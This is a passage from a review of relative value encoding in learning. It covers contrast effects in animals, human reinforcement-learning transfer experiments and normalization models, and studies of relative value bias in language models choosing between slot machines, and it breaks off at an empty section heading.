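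A delay can have the same effect as effort, but apparently only if the animal knows it is coming. DiGian, Friedrich and Zentall (2004) added a 6-second wait before one pair of colours. Pigeons that could not predict the wait showed no preference. When a line at the start of the trial signalled the wait, pigeons later chose the colour that had followed it 65.4% of the time. Leaving out an expected portion of food gave the same pattern, with no preference when the omission was unsignalled and a 66.7% preference when it was signalled.

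These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest form of Zentall's model, since an unexpected wait should also worsen the pigeon's condition before the colours appear. Another experiment suggests that anticipation itself affects preference. Clement and Zentall (2002) showed pigeons a line that led on some trials to a 30-peck requirement and on others directly to a pair of colours. A different line led to a one-peck requirement or to another pair. The pigeons never had to make the 30 pecks on trials with colours, but they still chose the colour associated with the 30-peck line 66.5% of the time.

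### Failed replications and rival explanations

Several laboratories have failed to reproduce within-trial contrast. Vasconcelos, Urcuioli and Lionello-DeNolf (2007) found no effect after training pigeons for 20 sessions beyond the point at which they had learned which colours earned food. Arantes and Grace (2007) found none after up to 27 extra sessions. Four of their pigeons trained for more than twice as long and preferred the colour that followed more pecks, but the preference was not statistically significant. Vasconcelos and Urcuioli (2008) trained four pigeons extensively, and the birds chose that colour about 62% of the time, which was also not significant.

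Zentall responds that the effect often needs up to 60 extra sessions, and that Arantes and Grace's pigeons had previously worked for infrequent rewards, which may have made 20 pecks less unpleasant. The first explanation fits poorly with the original experiment, which found the effect after only 20 extra sessions. Small samples are a more convincing explanation, because a 62% preference in four birds is close to the size of the original effect but could also be chance. In *Understanding preference shifts*, Meindl (2012) reviewed the successes and failures and concluded that the effect was still little understood.

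Even when the preference appears, contrast may not be the cause. According to the delay-reduction hypothesis, a signal becomes attractive if it shows that food is now much closer than it was at the start of the trial. Suppose twenty pecks take 15 seconds and one peck takes 1, and food comes 2 seconds after the colours appear. Green then appears after 15 of the trial's 17 seconds, and red after only 1 of 3, so green marks the larger relative reduction in delay.

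Singer, Berry and Zentall (2007) tested the delay-reduction hypothesis by making the two kinds of trial equally long. In one, a pigeon had to peck after 20 seconds, and in the other it had to avoid pecking for 20 seconds. The birds differed in which task they preferred. They chose the colour that followed their less preferred task 63.2% of the time, and the more strongly a bird preferred one task, the less it liked the colour that followed that task (a correlation of −0.78). Delay reduction predicts no preference between the colours here. It also does not easily explain the experiment with anticipated effort, in which the trials with colours were equally long.

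Meindl offers a third explanation based on motivating operations, events that temporarily change how well something works as a reward, as hunger does for food. This explanation would cover both the pigeons' pecking and the starlings' hunger.

### Contrast as a response to an uncertain environment

McNamara, Fawcett and Houston (2013) argue that successive contrast can be the best response to a changing world. In their mathematical model, an animal does not know the pattern of change in its environment, so it uses past conditions to predict future ones. According to the University of Bristol's *Why animals compare the present with the past*, an animal used to rich conditions treats a bad spell as a temporary "blip" and saves its effort until good conditions return, whereas one used to poor conditions expects them to last and has to keep working. The model also predicts positive contrast, in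 which animals work harder after conditions improve than animals that have always had rich conditions.

A simpler example, separate from the published model, shows how this works. An animal must collect 10 units of food over two days. It collects 1 unit an hour on a poor day and 5 on a rich day, and the cost of a day's foraging is the square of the hours spent. One animal's history leads it to expect a rich second day with probability 0.9, and another's with probability 0.1. Minimizing the expected cost gives these hours of foraging on the first day:

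| First day | Used to rich conditions (0.9) | Used to poor conditions (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1.2 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Rich | 1.5 hours | 1.9 hours |

On a poor day, an animal used to rich conditions works much less than one used to poor conditions, as in negative contrast. On a rich day, the animal used to poor conditions works more, as in positive contrast. The two animals differ only in what they expect tomorrow, and neither has a distorted view of what a unit of food is worth today.

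In the example, the contrast disappears if both animals give the rich day the same probability, even though their histories differ. With a fixed bias it would remain, because each animal would subtract its past rewards from its present ones whatever it knew about the future. If the contrast comes from expectations, an undershoot should shrink when a reliable signal shows that the poor conditions are permanent, and fade as a long bad spell changes the animal's expectations. This kind of contrast should not occur if past conditions don't help the animal predict the future.

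Crespi's results fit the model, but they also fit a simple bias. *Past experiences and future expectations generate context-dependent costs of foraging* studied gerbils in an enclosure with patches of food. The experimenters reduced the food in most patches and later restored it. In the second rich period, the gerbils spent more time foraging and harvested more food than in the first, although the patches were the same. The model and the bias both predict this increase, and the gerbils' greater experience of the enclosure might also have contributed.

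### Vigour, stored value and expectation

A rat that runs slowly after its reward is reduced may have stored a lower value for the food, may expect better food later, or may be frustrated. Amsel's frustration theory holds that an unexpected loss of reward produces an unpleasant emotional state that competes with running. This would reduce the rat's vigour (how fast or hard it responds) without changing which food it prefers.

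Contrast can appear in one measure of vigour but not in another, even within the same experiment. Flaherty and Caprio (1976) reduced a sucrose reward from 32% to 4% and found contrast in how much the rats drank but not in how fast they ran.

Animals can also respond more vigorously to the option they like less. Pigeons peck faster at a signal when the period after it will bring less food. Williams (1992) let pigeons choose between such a signal and a similar one that was not followed by less food, and they preferred the one they pecked more slowly. The fast pecking seems to be a learned response to the coming shortage. Williams (1981) placed a poor period between two rich ones. The extra pecking before the poor period lasted throughout training, while the extra pecking after it came mainly at the start of the second rich period and did not last over sessions.

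Choice tests are better evidence of a change in stored value. The pigeons trained while hungry, and those trained with 20 pecks, chose between two signals under the same conditions, so a general change in energy cannot explain which signal they chose. Crespi's design could include the same kind of test by letting a rat choose between the small reward and a fixed alternative after the shift.

To test for expectation, the experimenter must also vary what the animal can learn about the future. One group could be trained with brief poor periods and another with long ones, before both receive the same large reward followed by the same small one. If McNamara and colleagues are right, the group used to brief poor periods should slow down more. If the animals instead have a fixed bias towards comparing the present reward with the last one, both groups should slow down equally.

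## Relative encoding of outcomes in human learning experiments

Researchers who study relative value in people rely mainly on choices. Their standard experiment trains people on options in fixed contexts and then gives them a transfer test:

1. A participant sees two abstract symbols and picks one. Each symbol pays out with a fixed probability that the participant has to discover.
2. The participant sees what the chosen symbol paid. With complete feedback, the participant also sees what the other symbol would have paid. With partial feedback, that stays hidden.
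3. The same two symbols always appear together, so each pair is a context. Trials from different pairs usually come in mixed order.
4. After roughly 30 to 45 choices in each pair, the participant chooses between symbols from different pairs, usually without feedback.

### Preferring the worse option

*Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham, 2017) reports three experiments with complete feedback. In one, 21 people learned two pairs of symbols, one with payout probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 and the other with 0.8 and 0.7. After 40 choices in each pair, they chose between the 0.6 symbol and the 0.8 symbol. They went through this procedure eight times, with new symbols each time. On the first choice after the switch, they preferred the 0.6 symbol (p = 0.0035). Only that choice is a clean measure of what they had learned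 from the original pairs, because feedback continued after the switch and could influence later choices.

An agent that subtracts each pair's mean would make the same mistake. The means are 0.35 and 0.75, so the agent stores the 0.6 symbol as +0.25 and the 0.8 symbol as +0.05.

The other two experiments, with 30 and 24 people, make it unlikely that the unannounced switch simply confused participants. Participants in these experiments chose at chance between a 0.7 symbol learned beside a 0.5 and a 0.5 symbol learned beside a 0.3. Confusion could explain that, but so could relative encoding, since each symbol was 0.2 better than its partner. When the two symbols were equally good, such as a 0.7 learned beside a 0.2 and a 0.7 learned beside a 0.5, participants preferred the one with the worse partner, whereas confused participants would have had no preference.

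Klein and colleagues scanned the brains of the group of 24. Activity in the striatum, a region linked to prediction errors, rose when the chosen symbol paid out and fell when the other one did. It was also lower when participants expected the chosen symbol to do better than the other symbol. A prediction error for relative value should follow this pattern. No region showed the activity expected if the brain updated a separate absolute value for each symbol, although this kind of scan can miss short-lived signals.

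Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, also varied the amount of money. Their 60 participants learned four pairs of symbols. They could win €1 or 10 cents with two of the pairs and lose the same amounts with the other two. One symbol in each pair gave the better result 75% of the time, and the other 25%. The transfer test then offered every pairing of the eight symbols, without feedback.

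The better symbol in the 10-cent winning pair was worth 7.5 cents per choice on average, and the worse symbol in the €1 winning pair was worth 25 cents. Participants chose the 7.5-cent symbol on 71% of the trials in which it appeared and the 25-cent symbol on only 41%. These rates are averages over all pairings, but participants also tended to choose the 7.5-cent symbol when the two appeared together. They chose a symbol with an average loss of 2.5 cents more often than one with an average gain of 2.5 cents.

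*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reanalyzes data from Gold and colleagues on 75 participants, including 47 with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, who all learned with partial feedback. In the critical test choices, participants chose between the better option of a losing pair, which lost 10% or 20% of the time, and the worse option of a winning pair, which won 10% or 20% of the time. The reanalysis found that they chose the winning option only 40% of the time.

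### Formulas for relative value

Besides subtracting the context's mean, a learner can use range adaptation, which rescales a reward r by the lowest and highest rewards in its context:

(r − min) / (max − min)

Divisive normalization divides the reward by the sum of the rewards in the context:

r / (r₁ + r₂ + …)

The learner could also mix absolute and relative values:

v = (1 − ω) · absolute + ω · relative

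The weight ω runs from 0, for a purely absolute learner, to 1, for a purely relative one. The table applies these formulas to two contexts, one with rewards of 0 and 1 and the other with 0 and 10. The mixed learner uses range adaptation for its relative part.

| Encoding | 0 beside 1 | 1 beside 0 | 0 beside 10 | 10 beside 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Minus the mean | −0.5 | +0.5 | −5 | +5 |
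| Range adaptation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Divisive normalization | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed, ω = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 |

When one context offers rewards of 0 or 1 and another offers 0 or 10, range adaptation and divisive normalization give the 1 and the 10 the same value. Subtracting each context's mean keeps the value of the 10 higher than that of the 1, but gives the two zeros different values.

When the rewards are uncertain, all three relative encodings can reverse a preference. Suppose one option in each context pays the larger reward 75% of the time and the other pays it 25% of the time. The worse option in the 0-or-10 context is worth 2.5 on average, and the better option in the 0-or-1 context is worth 0.75. Range adaptation and dividing by the sum of the two possible rewards both store these values as 0.25 and 0.75. Subtracting the context means, 5 and 0.5, gives −2.5 and +0.25. Bavard's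 group ran this design with 800 people in 2021. In the reanalysis by Molinaro and Collins, participants chose the option worth 2.5 only 42% of the time.

A mixed learner stores 2.5(1 − ω) + 0.25ω for the option worth 2.5 and 0.75 for the other, so it prefers the worse option only when ω exceeds 0.78. This threshold depends on the units of reward, so an estimate of ω means little without the scale of the rewards. If the learner first divides every reward by 10, so that the largest reward counts as 1, the options are worth 0.25 and 0.075 in absolute terms and the threshold falls to 0.26.

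The rewards in the 2018 experiment, measured in euros, are on this smaller scale. Bavard and colleagues found that a mixed model fitted participants' choices better than a purely absolute or purely relative one, with an average ω of 0.50 in the transfer test. At that weight, the stored value is 0.25 for the symbol worth 25 cents and about 0.41 for the symbol worth 7.5 cents. It is about 0.36 for the symbol that loses 2.5 cents and 0.14 for the one that wins 2.5 cents. In both pairs, participants preferred the symbol with the higher stored value.

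Diminishing sensitivity to money could explain part of this. If €1 feels only twice as good as 10 cents, a 25% chance of €1 is less attractive than a 75% chance of 10 cents. A model with this feature predicted choices during learning as well as the mixed model did. But it can't explain why participants preferred a losing symbol to a winning one, a preference that became apparent only in the transfer test. A model that stores absolute values and rescales them when choosing also fails, because it still correctly ranks symbols from different pairs.

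Range adaptation does not predict the preference for the 0.6 symbol over the 0.8 symbol in the experiment by Klein and colleagues. Every symbol gave either one reward or nothing, so the lowest and highest outcomes were the same in both pairs, and rescaling by them still gives the 0.8 symbol the higher value. Rescaling each symbol's average instead gives both symbols a value of 1, because each was the better of its pair. Subtracting the pair's mean or the other symbol's outcome does predict the preference.

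### Why relative encoding helps during learning

Learners don't always choose the option with the highest stored value. Models usually describe this with the softmax rule, in which the probability of choosing the better of two options is

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

Here Δ is the difference between the stored values, and β sets how closely choices follow that difference. Suppose a learner that stores absolute values has β = 0.5 and the options always give the rewards in the table. Once it has learned the values, it chooses the 10 over the 0 on 99% of trials but the 1 over the 0 on only 62%.

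Raising β to 5 would make the learner reliably choose 1 over 0. But in the 0-or-10 context, it would then almost never try the option that seemed worse, even if that option seemed worse only because of early bad luck. With range adaptation, the difference is 1 in both contexts, and β = 5 gives 99% accuracy in each. If the learner starts with estimates of zero, sees both outcomes and has a learning rate of 0.2, it passes 90% accuracy after three trials in either context. The absolute learner with β = 0.5 also needs three trials in the 0-or-10 context, but never reaches 90% in the 0-or-1 context.

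People fall between these extremes. Participants in Bavard and colleagues' experiment learned somewhat better with €1 at stake than with 10 cents, but the gap was smaller than an absolute learner would show. Those with a higher ω chose better in the 10-cent pairs, where ω accounted for 19% of the variation in accuracy, and worse in the transfer test, where it accounted for 42%. Some of this relationship is inevitable because ω is estimated from the same people's choices. Still, it fits the calculation above, in which rescaling helps most when the stakes are small but discards the information needed to compare contexts.

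### Adding a third option

Most two-option experiments cannot distinguish range adaptation from divisive normalization. Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, separated them by adding a middle option to some contexts. This raises the sum of the rewards but leaves the lowest and highest unchanged. They used four contexts, with average rewards of 14 and 50 points, 14, 32 and 50, 14 and 86, and 14, 50 and 86. The actual rewards varied slightly around these averages. The formulas give the following values to some of the options:

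| Reward | Learned beside | Minus the mean | Divisive normalization | Range adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | +18 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 50 | 14 and 32 | +18 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 50 | 14 and 86 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 86 | 14 | +36 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 86 | 14 and 50 | +36 | 0.57 | 1 |

Under divisive normalization, the best option in a context should lose value when a middle option is added. Participants showed no such drop in the transfer test. Across three versions of the experiment, with 50 people each, they chose the best options from three-option contexts slightly more often than those from two-option contexts, which none of the models predicted. They also chose an option worth 50 less often if they had learned it alongside options worth 14 and 86 than if it had been the best option in its context, whereas a learner that encoded absolute values would value it the same in both cases.

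Range adaptation fitted the choices better than divisive normalization or absolute values, but it also mispredicted some choices. Participants chose the 86s somewhat more often than the 50s that had been best in their contexts, although range adaptation gives both a value of 1. The table suggests that subtracting the mean would predict this difference, but Bavard and Palminteri did not include that model in their comparison. The evidence against divisive normalization in this kind of task is therefore stronger than the evidence for range adaptation over every alternative.

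Participants also valued middle options only slightly more than the worst ones. Range adaptation alone would give middle options a value of 0.5, halfway between the worst and the best. The model fitted better when the researchers raised the range-adapted values to a power, which averaged about 3 across participants. A power of 3 reduces 0.5 to 0.125.

One possible reason is that people rarely choose a middle option when a better one is available, and may pay less attention to outcomes they don't receive. Bavard and Palminteri tested this with another 200 people. In some contexts, the best option stayed on the screen but was unavailable on half or three quarters of the trials, so participants chose the middle option much more often. They then valued it much more highly, about halfway between the worst and best options, even though the range of rewards had not changed. The researchers concluded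 that people give more weight to outcomes they obtain than to those they forgo, probably because they pay more attention to what they obtain. The role of attention is an inference, because the researchers did not measure where participants looked.

Participants also rated each symbol's average reward on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings put the symbols in almost the same order as their choices did. People therefore misjudge the rewards themselves, and do not just have a habit of picking certain symbols.

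### A reward for reaching the goal

Molinaro and Collins argue that people may not rescale outcomes at all. In their model, the learner receives the actual reward plus an internal signal for having reached its goal of choosing the best option available. It learns from

ω · g + (1 − ω) · r

where g is 1 if the outcome is the best one available on that trial and 0 otherwise. For the two-option task in the 2018 experiment, this formula is mathematically equivalent to the mixture of absolute and relative value. The two ideas come apart if an option is sometimes the best one available and sometimes not, while the range of its context stays the same.

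Molinaro and Collins based an experiment on that difference. Fifty people learned two sets of three symbols, worth 14, 50 and 86 points in each set. All three symbols in a set appeared together on 20 trials. In one set, the 50-point symbol appeared with only the 14-point symbol on another 20 trials, where it was the best choice. In the other set, the 50-point symbol appeared with only the 86-point symbol on another 20 trials, so it was never the best choice.

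Range adaptation gives both middle symbols a value of 0.5. With the goal signal, their values differ. If 100 points count as 1 and ω is 0.46, the average in the fitted model, the 50-point symbol that was best on half its trials has a value of 0.46 × 0.5 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.50. The other 50-point symbol gets no goal signal, so its value is 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.27.

In 76% of direct choices between the two symbols, participants took the one that had often been the best available. They rated it at 56 points on average and the other at 39, although both gave 50. The same pattern appeared in a second sample of 55 people.

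Range adaptation could still explain the result if participants treated each combination of symbols as a separate context, because a 50 seen with only a 14 would then be at the top of its range. Molinaro and Collins therefore ran a version in which the unavailable symbol and its outcome stayed on the screen, and the preference remained. This makes range adaptation a less likely explanation, though people may still ignore an option they can't choose.

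### Repeating earlier choices

Participants also chose one of those middle symbols far more often than the other during learning. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, propose that such repetition is enough to explain the preferences in transfer tests. Their learner stores absolute values by the ordinary rule and adds a bias, h, for each option. After every choice in a context, the bias of the chosen option moves towards 1 and the biases of the others move towards 0:

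- chosen: h ← h + η(1 − h)
- not chosen: h ← h + η(0 − h)

The learner then compares options by Q + h. If it chooses an option on 70% of the trials in its context, the bias settles around 0.7.

A bias toward options chosen often could explain why people prefer some losing options to winning ones. Suppose a learner chooses the better option in each pair 70% of the time. The better option in a losing pair is worth −0.1 and has a bias of 0.7, for a total of 0.6. The worse option in a winning pair is worth +0.1 and has a bias of 0.3, for a total of 0.4. The learner takes the losing option even though the learner's value estimates are correct.

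Wagner and colleagues first replicated the basic finding in three versions of the task by Klein and colleagues, with 94 people. Given two equally good symbols, 73% preferred the one that had been paired with a much worse symbol to the one that had been paired with a symbol closer in value. Participants also chose the preferred symbol more often during learning, because a much worse alternative makes the better symbol easier to identify.

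The researchers varied how often each pair of symbols appeared to separate the effect of repetition from that of relative value. One pair had reward probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 and appeared 50 times, while the other had probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 and appeared 30 times. Under relative encoding, the 0.7 symbol learned beside the 0.4 symbol should be preferred, but only 29% of the 49 participants chose it on the first transfer trial. Most preferred the symbol they had chosen more often during learning. Subtracting the mean cannot alone explain this reversal.

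Accumulated reward is another candidate besides repetition, because participants who choose a symbol more often also collect more reward from it. If they chose the better symbol on 70% of trials in both pairs, they would have received about 24 rewards from the better symbol in the frequent pair and 15 from the better symbol in the other pair. A learner that added up its rewards would therefore make the same choice as one that repeats its actions. But adding up rewards does not explain the data of Gold and colleagues, where participants usually preferred a symbol that had only ever cost them money to one that had sometimes won them money.

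Another experiment by Wagner and colleagues used two pairs of symbols, with reward probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in the first and 0.76 and 0.56 in the second. Subtracting each pair's mean gives the better symbols equal values. When participants learned the second pair easily, 83% of 29 people chose the 0.76 symbol over the 0.6 symbol. When misleading early feedback made the 0.76 symbol harder to identify, participants chose it less often during learning, and only half of 30 people later preferred it. A tendency to repeat earlier choices can explain the difference, but the early feedback may also have lowered participants' estimates of the symbol's value.

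The researchers also examined whether repetition was related to preference across 15 data sets, including those of Klein and colleagues and Bavard and colleagues. When two options in the transfer test were equally valuable, participants tended to prefer the one they had chosen more often during learning (a correlation of 0.62). The researchers report that their model fitted the data better than the normalization and goal-signal models they tested.

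A correlation of this kind does not show which came first, because someone who gives an option a high relative value will also choose it more often. Klein and colleagues had found no effect of choice frequency on choices between equally good symbols in their own experiments, though with 30 and 24 participants they could have missed one. The experiment that varied how often each pair appeared is better evidence for an effect of repetition, because the researchers controlled the number of trials.

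Participants gave higher ratings to options they had chosen more often, even when the alternatives were equally good. A tendency to repeat actions cannot explain this by itself, because it would affect choices without making people think the option gives more reward. Either repetition also changes the stored value, or something else raises both the value and the number of choices.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by having the computer choose participants' symbols during learning. Participants would take two equally good symbols equally often and see all the outcomes, but one symbol would be paired with a much worse alternative than the other. If they still preferred one of the two, repetition could not be the cause. Bavard and Palminteri added forced choices to two of their experiments and found no measurable change in the results, but they used only five forced choices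 per symbol, alongside 45 free choices in each context.

### What strengthens or weakens the effect

Seeing the outcome of the unchosen option strengthens relative encoding. In the experiments by Bavard and colleagues, the average ω was 0.34 among participants who never saw that outcome and 0.58 among those who saw it on half the trials. Complete feedback makes the comparison easier but isn't necessary, since Gold and colleagues found the reversal with partial feedback alone.

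In the data from 800 people, Molinaro and Collins estimated an average weight on the goal signal of 0.59 when participants learned one pair at a time and 0.52 when the pairs were mixed. The weight was 0.60 with complete feedback and 0.53 with partial feedback. They suggest that learning one pair at a time and getting complete feedback both help people work out which option is best in each context.

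Relative encoding also seems to develop as people learn what the contexts are. Bavard and colleagues found that an absolute model predicted choices better than a relative model in the first 40 trials of a session, but worse in the last 40. Nobody had told the participants that the symbols came in fixed pairs, but 72% correctly said afterwards that they did, and half knew how many pairs there were. Those who answered more of these questions correctly tended to have a higher ω. The pairs appeared in mixed order, so slow habituation to one level of reward is an unlikely explanation.

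Instructions can direct people's attention to absolute value. Hayes and Wedell (2022) interrupted a learning task to ask some participants how they felt about particular options and others how much reward they expected from those options. According to Molinaro and Collins, participants who estimated the rewards showed a weaker context effect in the transfer test.

People can also change their encoding when the task gives them a reason to. A participant who expects to choose only within the training pairs has little use for absolute values. Juechems and colleagues (2022) gave people choices that mixed options from different contexts, and those people later relied less on relative value. This fits the idea that people store the information they expect to need. It is also evidence that a fixed limit on how the brain records rewards does not fully explain relative encoding.

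Feedback after the switch corrects the error slowly. Klein and colleagues kept showing participants both outcomes, but the preference between equally good symbols took up to ten trials to fade. Changes in task or instructions have not removed the effect completely either. Bavard and Palminteri point out that neither Hayes and Wedell nor Juechems and colleagues found a condition in which people's values were fully independent of context.

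## Relative value bias in language-model agents

A large language model is a program trained to predict the next word in a text. It can learn from rewards without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model keeps no record of earlier requests, so the experimenter lists all the outcomes so far, including the rewards, in each new prompt and asks for the next choice. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models a numerical reward after each answer, then prompted them again with all their earlier answers and rewards. The answers improved as this record grew, even when the model itself supplied the rewards.

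An agent that uses the ordinary learning rule keeps a value estimate and discards the individual rewards, whereas a language model still has every reward in its prompt. If a slot machine has paid 20, 21 and 22 dollars, the model can work out the average whenever it has to choose. Unlike the relative learners described earlier, it therefore cannot lose the information that one pair of options has higher rewards than another, though it may not use that information.

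### Eight slot machines

Hayes and colleagues ran their experiment with eight slot machines in December 2023 and January 2024, with 30 runs for each of four models. The machines were in four pairs, with average payoffs of 15 and 18, 21 and 24, 27 and 30, and 33 and 36 dollars. Each machine's payoffs had a standard deviation of 1 dollar. In the prompt, they listed what both machines had paid in each round and asked the model to choose one without explaining why.

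By the fifth choice in each pair, GPT-4-Turbo chose the better machine 99% of the time and Llama-2-70B 82%. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 71% and Llama-2-13B only 58%, so the researchers left these two models out of the transfer test.

If a model chooses by absolute value, how often it chooses each machine in the transfer test should rise steadily from the 15-dollar machine to the 36-dollar machine. If it chooses by relative value, the rates should zig-zag, with high rates for the machines that were better in their pairs and low rates for the others. GPT-4-Turbo produced a clear zig-zag, while Llama-2-70B produced a weak one that was not statistically significant.

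The researchers also tried four changes to the prompt. The table shows how often each model chose the better-paying machine over the 18-dollar one.

| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo: 21 | 27 | 33 | Llama-2-70B: 21 | 27 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral record | 17% | 80% | 90% | 50% | 63% | 87% |
| Differences spelled out | 3% | 31% | 63% | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| Each outcome on its own line | 87% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 80% | 87% |
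| Rate feelings first | 30% | 70% | 100% | 60% | 87% | 100% |
| Estimate payoffs first | 97% | 93% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 97% |

With the neutral record, GPT-4-Turbo usually chose the machine that paid 18 dollars on average over the one that paid 21, but it chose the higher-paying machine when the difference was larger. When the differences were spelled out, for example by adding that one machine had paid 4 dollars more than the other, Llama-2-70B chose the 33-dollar machine over the 18-dollar one in only 6 of 30 runs.

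Asking the models to estimate how many dollars each machine would pay almost eliminated the bias. A similar instruction had reduced but not removed the bias in people. Asking the models to rate their feelings about each machine from 1 to 7 before choosing made little difference, so giving each machine a number first was not enough by itself. The ratings themselves followed the zig-zag.

### Five tasks and four models

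In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) extended the experiment to five tasks based on human studies. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral-8x7B with two prompts, one neutral and one that compared the outcomes in each round. They ran each combination of task, model and prompt 30 times, for a total of 1,200 runs.

Explicit comparisons raised the models' accuracy in choosing within the original pairs during training from .746 to .815, but lowered their accuracy in choosing between options from different pairs in the transfer test from .771 to .734. People show the same pattern. The effect varied by model. GPT-4 was already close to perfect during training in four of the tasks and gained nothing from the comparisons, while Llama-2-70B became slightly more accurate in the transfer test.

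To measure the bias, the researchers counted how often a model chose the option with the higher relative value. A rate above that of an ideal agent, which always takes the better-paying option, is a sign of bias. In the task with eight slot machines, 16 of the 28 possible pairs match a machine that was better in its original pair with one that was worse. The machine that had been better pays more in 10 of those 16 pairs, so the ideal agent's rate is 10/16, or .625.

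| Task | Ideal agent | Neutral prompt | Explicit comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses of €1 or 10 cents | .625 | .643 | .776 |
| One point or nothing | .750 | .738 | .787 |
| Eight machines, 15 to 36 dollars | .625 | .721 | .926 |
| Pairs and triplets, 14 to 86 dollars | .969 | .811 | .936 |
| Machines that win often or win big | .500 | .577 | .721 |

The bias was statistically significant in two tasks with the neutral prompt and in four with explicit comparisons. The task with pairs and triplets could not reveal the bias because no choice in its transfer test pitted relative value against absolute value.

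The rates imply a minimum number of errors. Even if the models got all 10 easy pairs right in the eight-machine task, a rate of .926 means that they chose the worse machine in about 80% of the six difficult pairs. With the neutral prompt, the figure is 26%. If they also made mistakes on the easy pairs, they must have made more on the difficult ones.

GPT-4 had both the highest accuracy in the transfer test, .847, and the strongest bias overall. This is possible because a model that makes few random errors can still fail consistently on the few pairs where relative value is misleading. In a shorter version with two pairs, GPT-4 chose the 21-dollar machine over the 18-dollar one once in 57 runs.

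### A model of the choices

The researchers described the choices with the same mixture of absolute and relative value used for people, in which ω is the weight on relative value. They calculated the absolute part by rescaling each reward by the range of all rewards so far, and the relative part by rescaling it by the range of the current round. With two machines, the relative part is 1 for the higher payoff and 0 for the lower.

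If the full range is 15 to 36 dollars, an agent of this kind prefers the 18-dollar machine to the 21-dollar machine when ω exceeds 0.125, to the 27-dollar machine when ω exceeds 0.30, and to the 33-dollar machine when ω exceeds 0.42. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025), the journal version of the study, reports an average ω of 0.109 with the neutral prompt and 0.257 with explicit comparisons. These averages probably understate the bias in the eight-machine task, where three of the four models strongly preferred the 18-dollar machine to the 33-dollar machine when the prompt included comparisons.

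Rescaling each round separately also discards how much more one option pays than the other. In the last task, one machine paid 27 dollars in 80% of rounds and 12 dollars in the rest, for an average of 24. The machine paired with it always paid 26. The first machine's relative value is 0.8 because it wins 80% of rounds, even though it wins by 1 dollar and loses by 14. The language models tended to prefer options that won most rounds even if they paid less on average, as people sometimes do.

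Confirmation bias may instead explain the result in the task where each choice earned one point or nothing. One pair of options gave a point with probability 0.1 or 0.4, and the other with probability 0.6 or 0.9. A learner with confirmation bias gives more weight to outcomes that support its current preference, such as wins from the 0.4 option, which is the better of its pair, and failures of the 0.6 option, which is the worse of its pair. It can therefore come to value the 0.4 option above the 0.6 option without encoding any outcome relative to another. Models with absolute encoding fitted this task best.

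### Relative value inside a model

The language models in these experiments had all been further trained as chat assistants. To test whether that training was necessary for the bias, Hayes and colleagues used Gemma-7B, which had only learned to predict text. With the neutral prompt, it chose the option with the higher relative value 61% of the time, close to the ideal 62.5%. With explicit comparisons, it did so 91% of the time, so the bias can arise without assistant training.

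The researchers also recorded the activity of the 3,072 units in Gemma's final hidden layer just before each choice. They tested whether each unit's activity varied with the difference in absolute value between the two machines, the difference in relative value, or both.

| Units whose activity tracked | Neutral prompt | Explicit comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 19% | 2% |
| Relative value | 3% | 72% |

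The wording of the record therefore changed both the model's representations and its choices. But the final layer comes just before the output, so some of this activity may reflect the choice the model was about to make. The measurement does not show where in the network the comparison began.

### Reward scale and rigidity in newer models

Developers have since replaced all of these models. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of either study on models from 2025 or 2026, so the results may not describe current agents. Newer bandit experiments have examined other ways rewards in a prompt affect choices.

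Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave language models three options with average rewards of either 75, 50 and 25 or −25, −50 and −75. The second set is 100 lower throughout, so the order of the options and the differences between them are the same. The models explored much more when the rewards were negative, except for those that already tried every option when the rewards were positive.

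In a further test, the researchers made the model's first choice for it and gave it a reward between −2 and 2. OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B were much more likely to switch after a negative reward. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite showed this effect only in a clothing-recommendation task with meaningful option names. The size of the reward had no clear effect. The sign of the reward affected switching even though the models could reason before answering. The size of this effect is uncertain because the main experiment had only 10 runs per condition and the further test had only 20.

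Austin and colleagues suggest that the models expect rewards on a certain scale because of their training text. An ordinary learner whose value estimates start at zero can behave the same way. If its first reward is 25, a greedy learner stays with that option because the untried ones are still valued at zero, but a first reward of −25 leads it to explore. The models may also treat unknown options as worth zero. In either case, a designer who subtracts a constant from every reward in a prompt can change which options the model discovers.

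Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, found that GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek often settled on one of two equally rewarding options. The models chose between two planets that each gave gold coins 25% of the time. Each model completed 200 runs of 100 choices under each of four sampling settings. With the least random setting, each model chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs, and changed planets after only 3% to 9% of choices that gave no coins.

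On the first trial, the models almost always chose planet X, and early wins could lead them to keep choosing it. Someone who saw only one run might therefore think a model strongly preferred one of two equal options. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing, and the researchers did not vary the size of the reward.

The record in this experiment also included which planet the model had chosen before. The prompts in the first study by Hayes and colleagues listed both payoffs but not which machine the model had picked. So a tendency to repeat earlier choices, which may explain part of the bias in people, cannot explain the preference for the 18-dollar machine in that study.

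### Possible explanations

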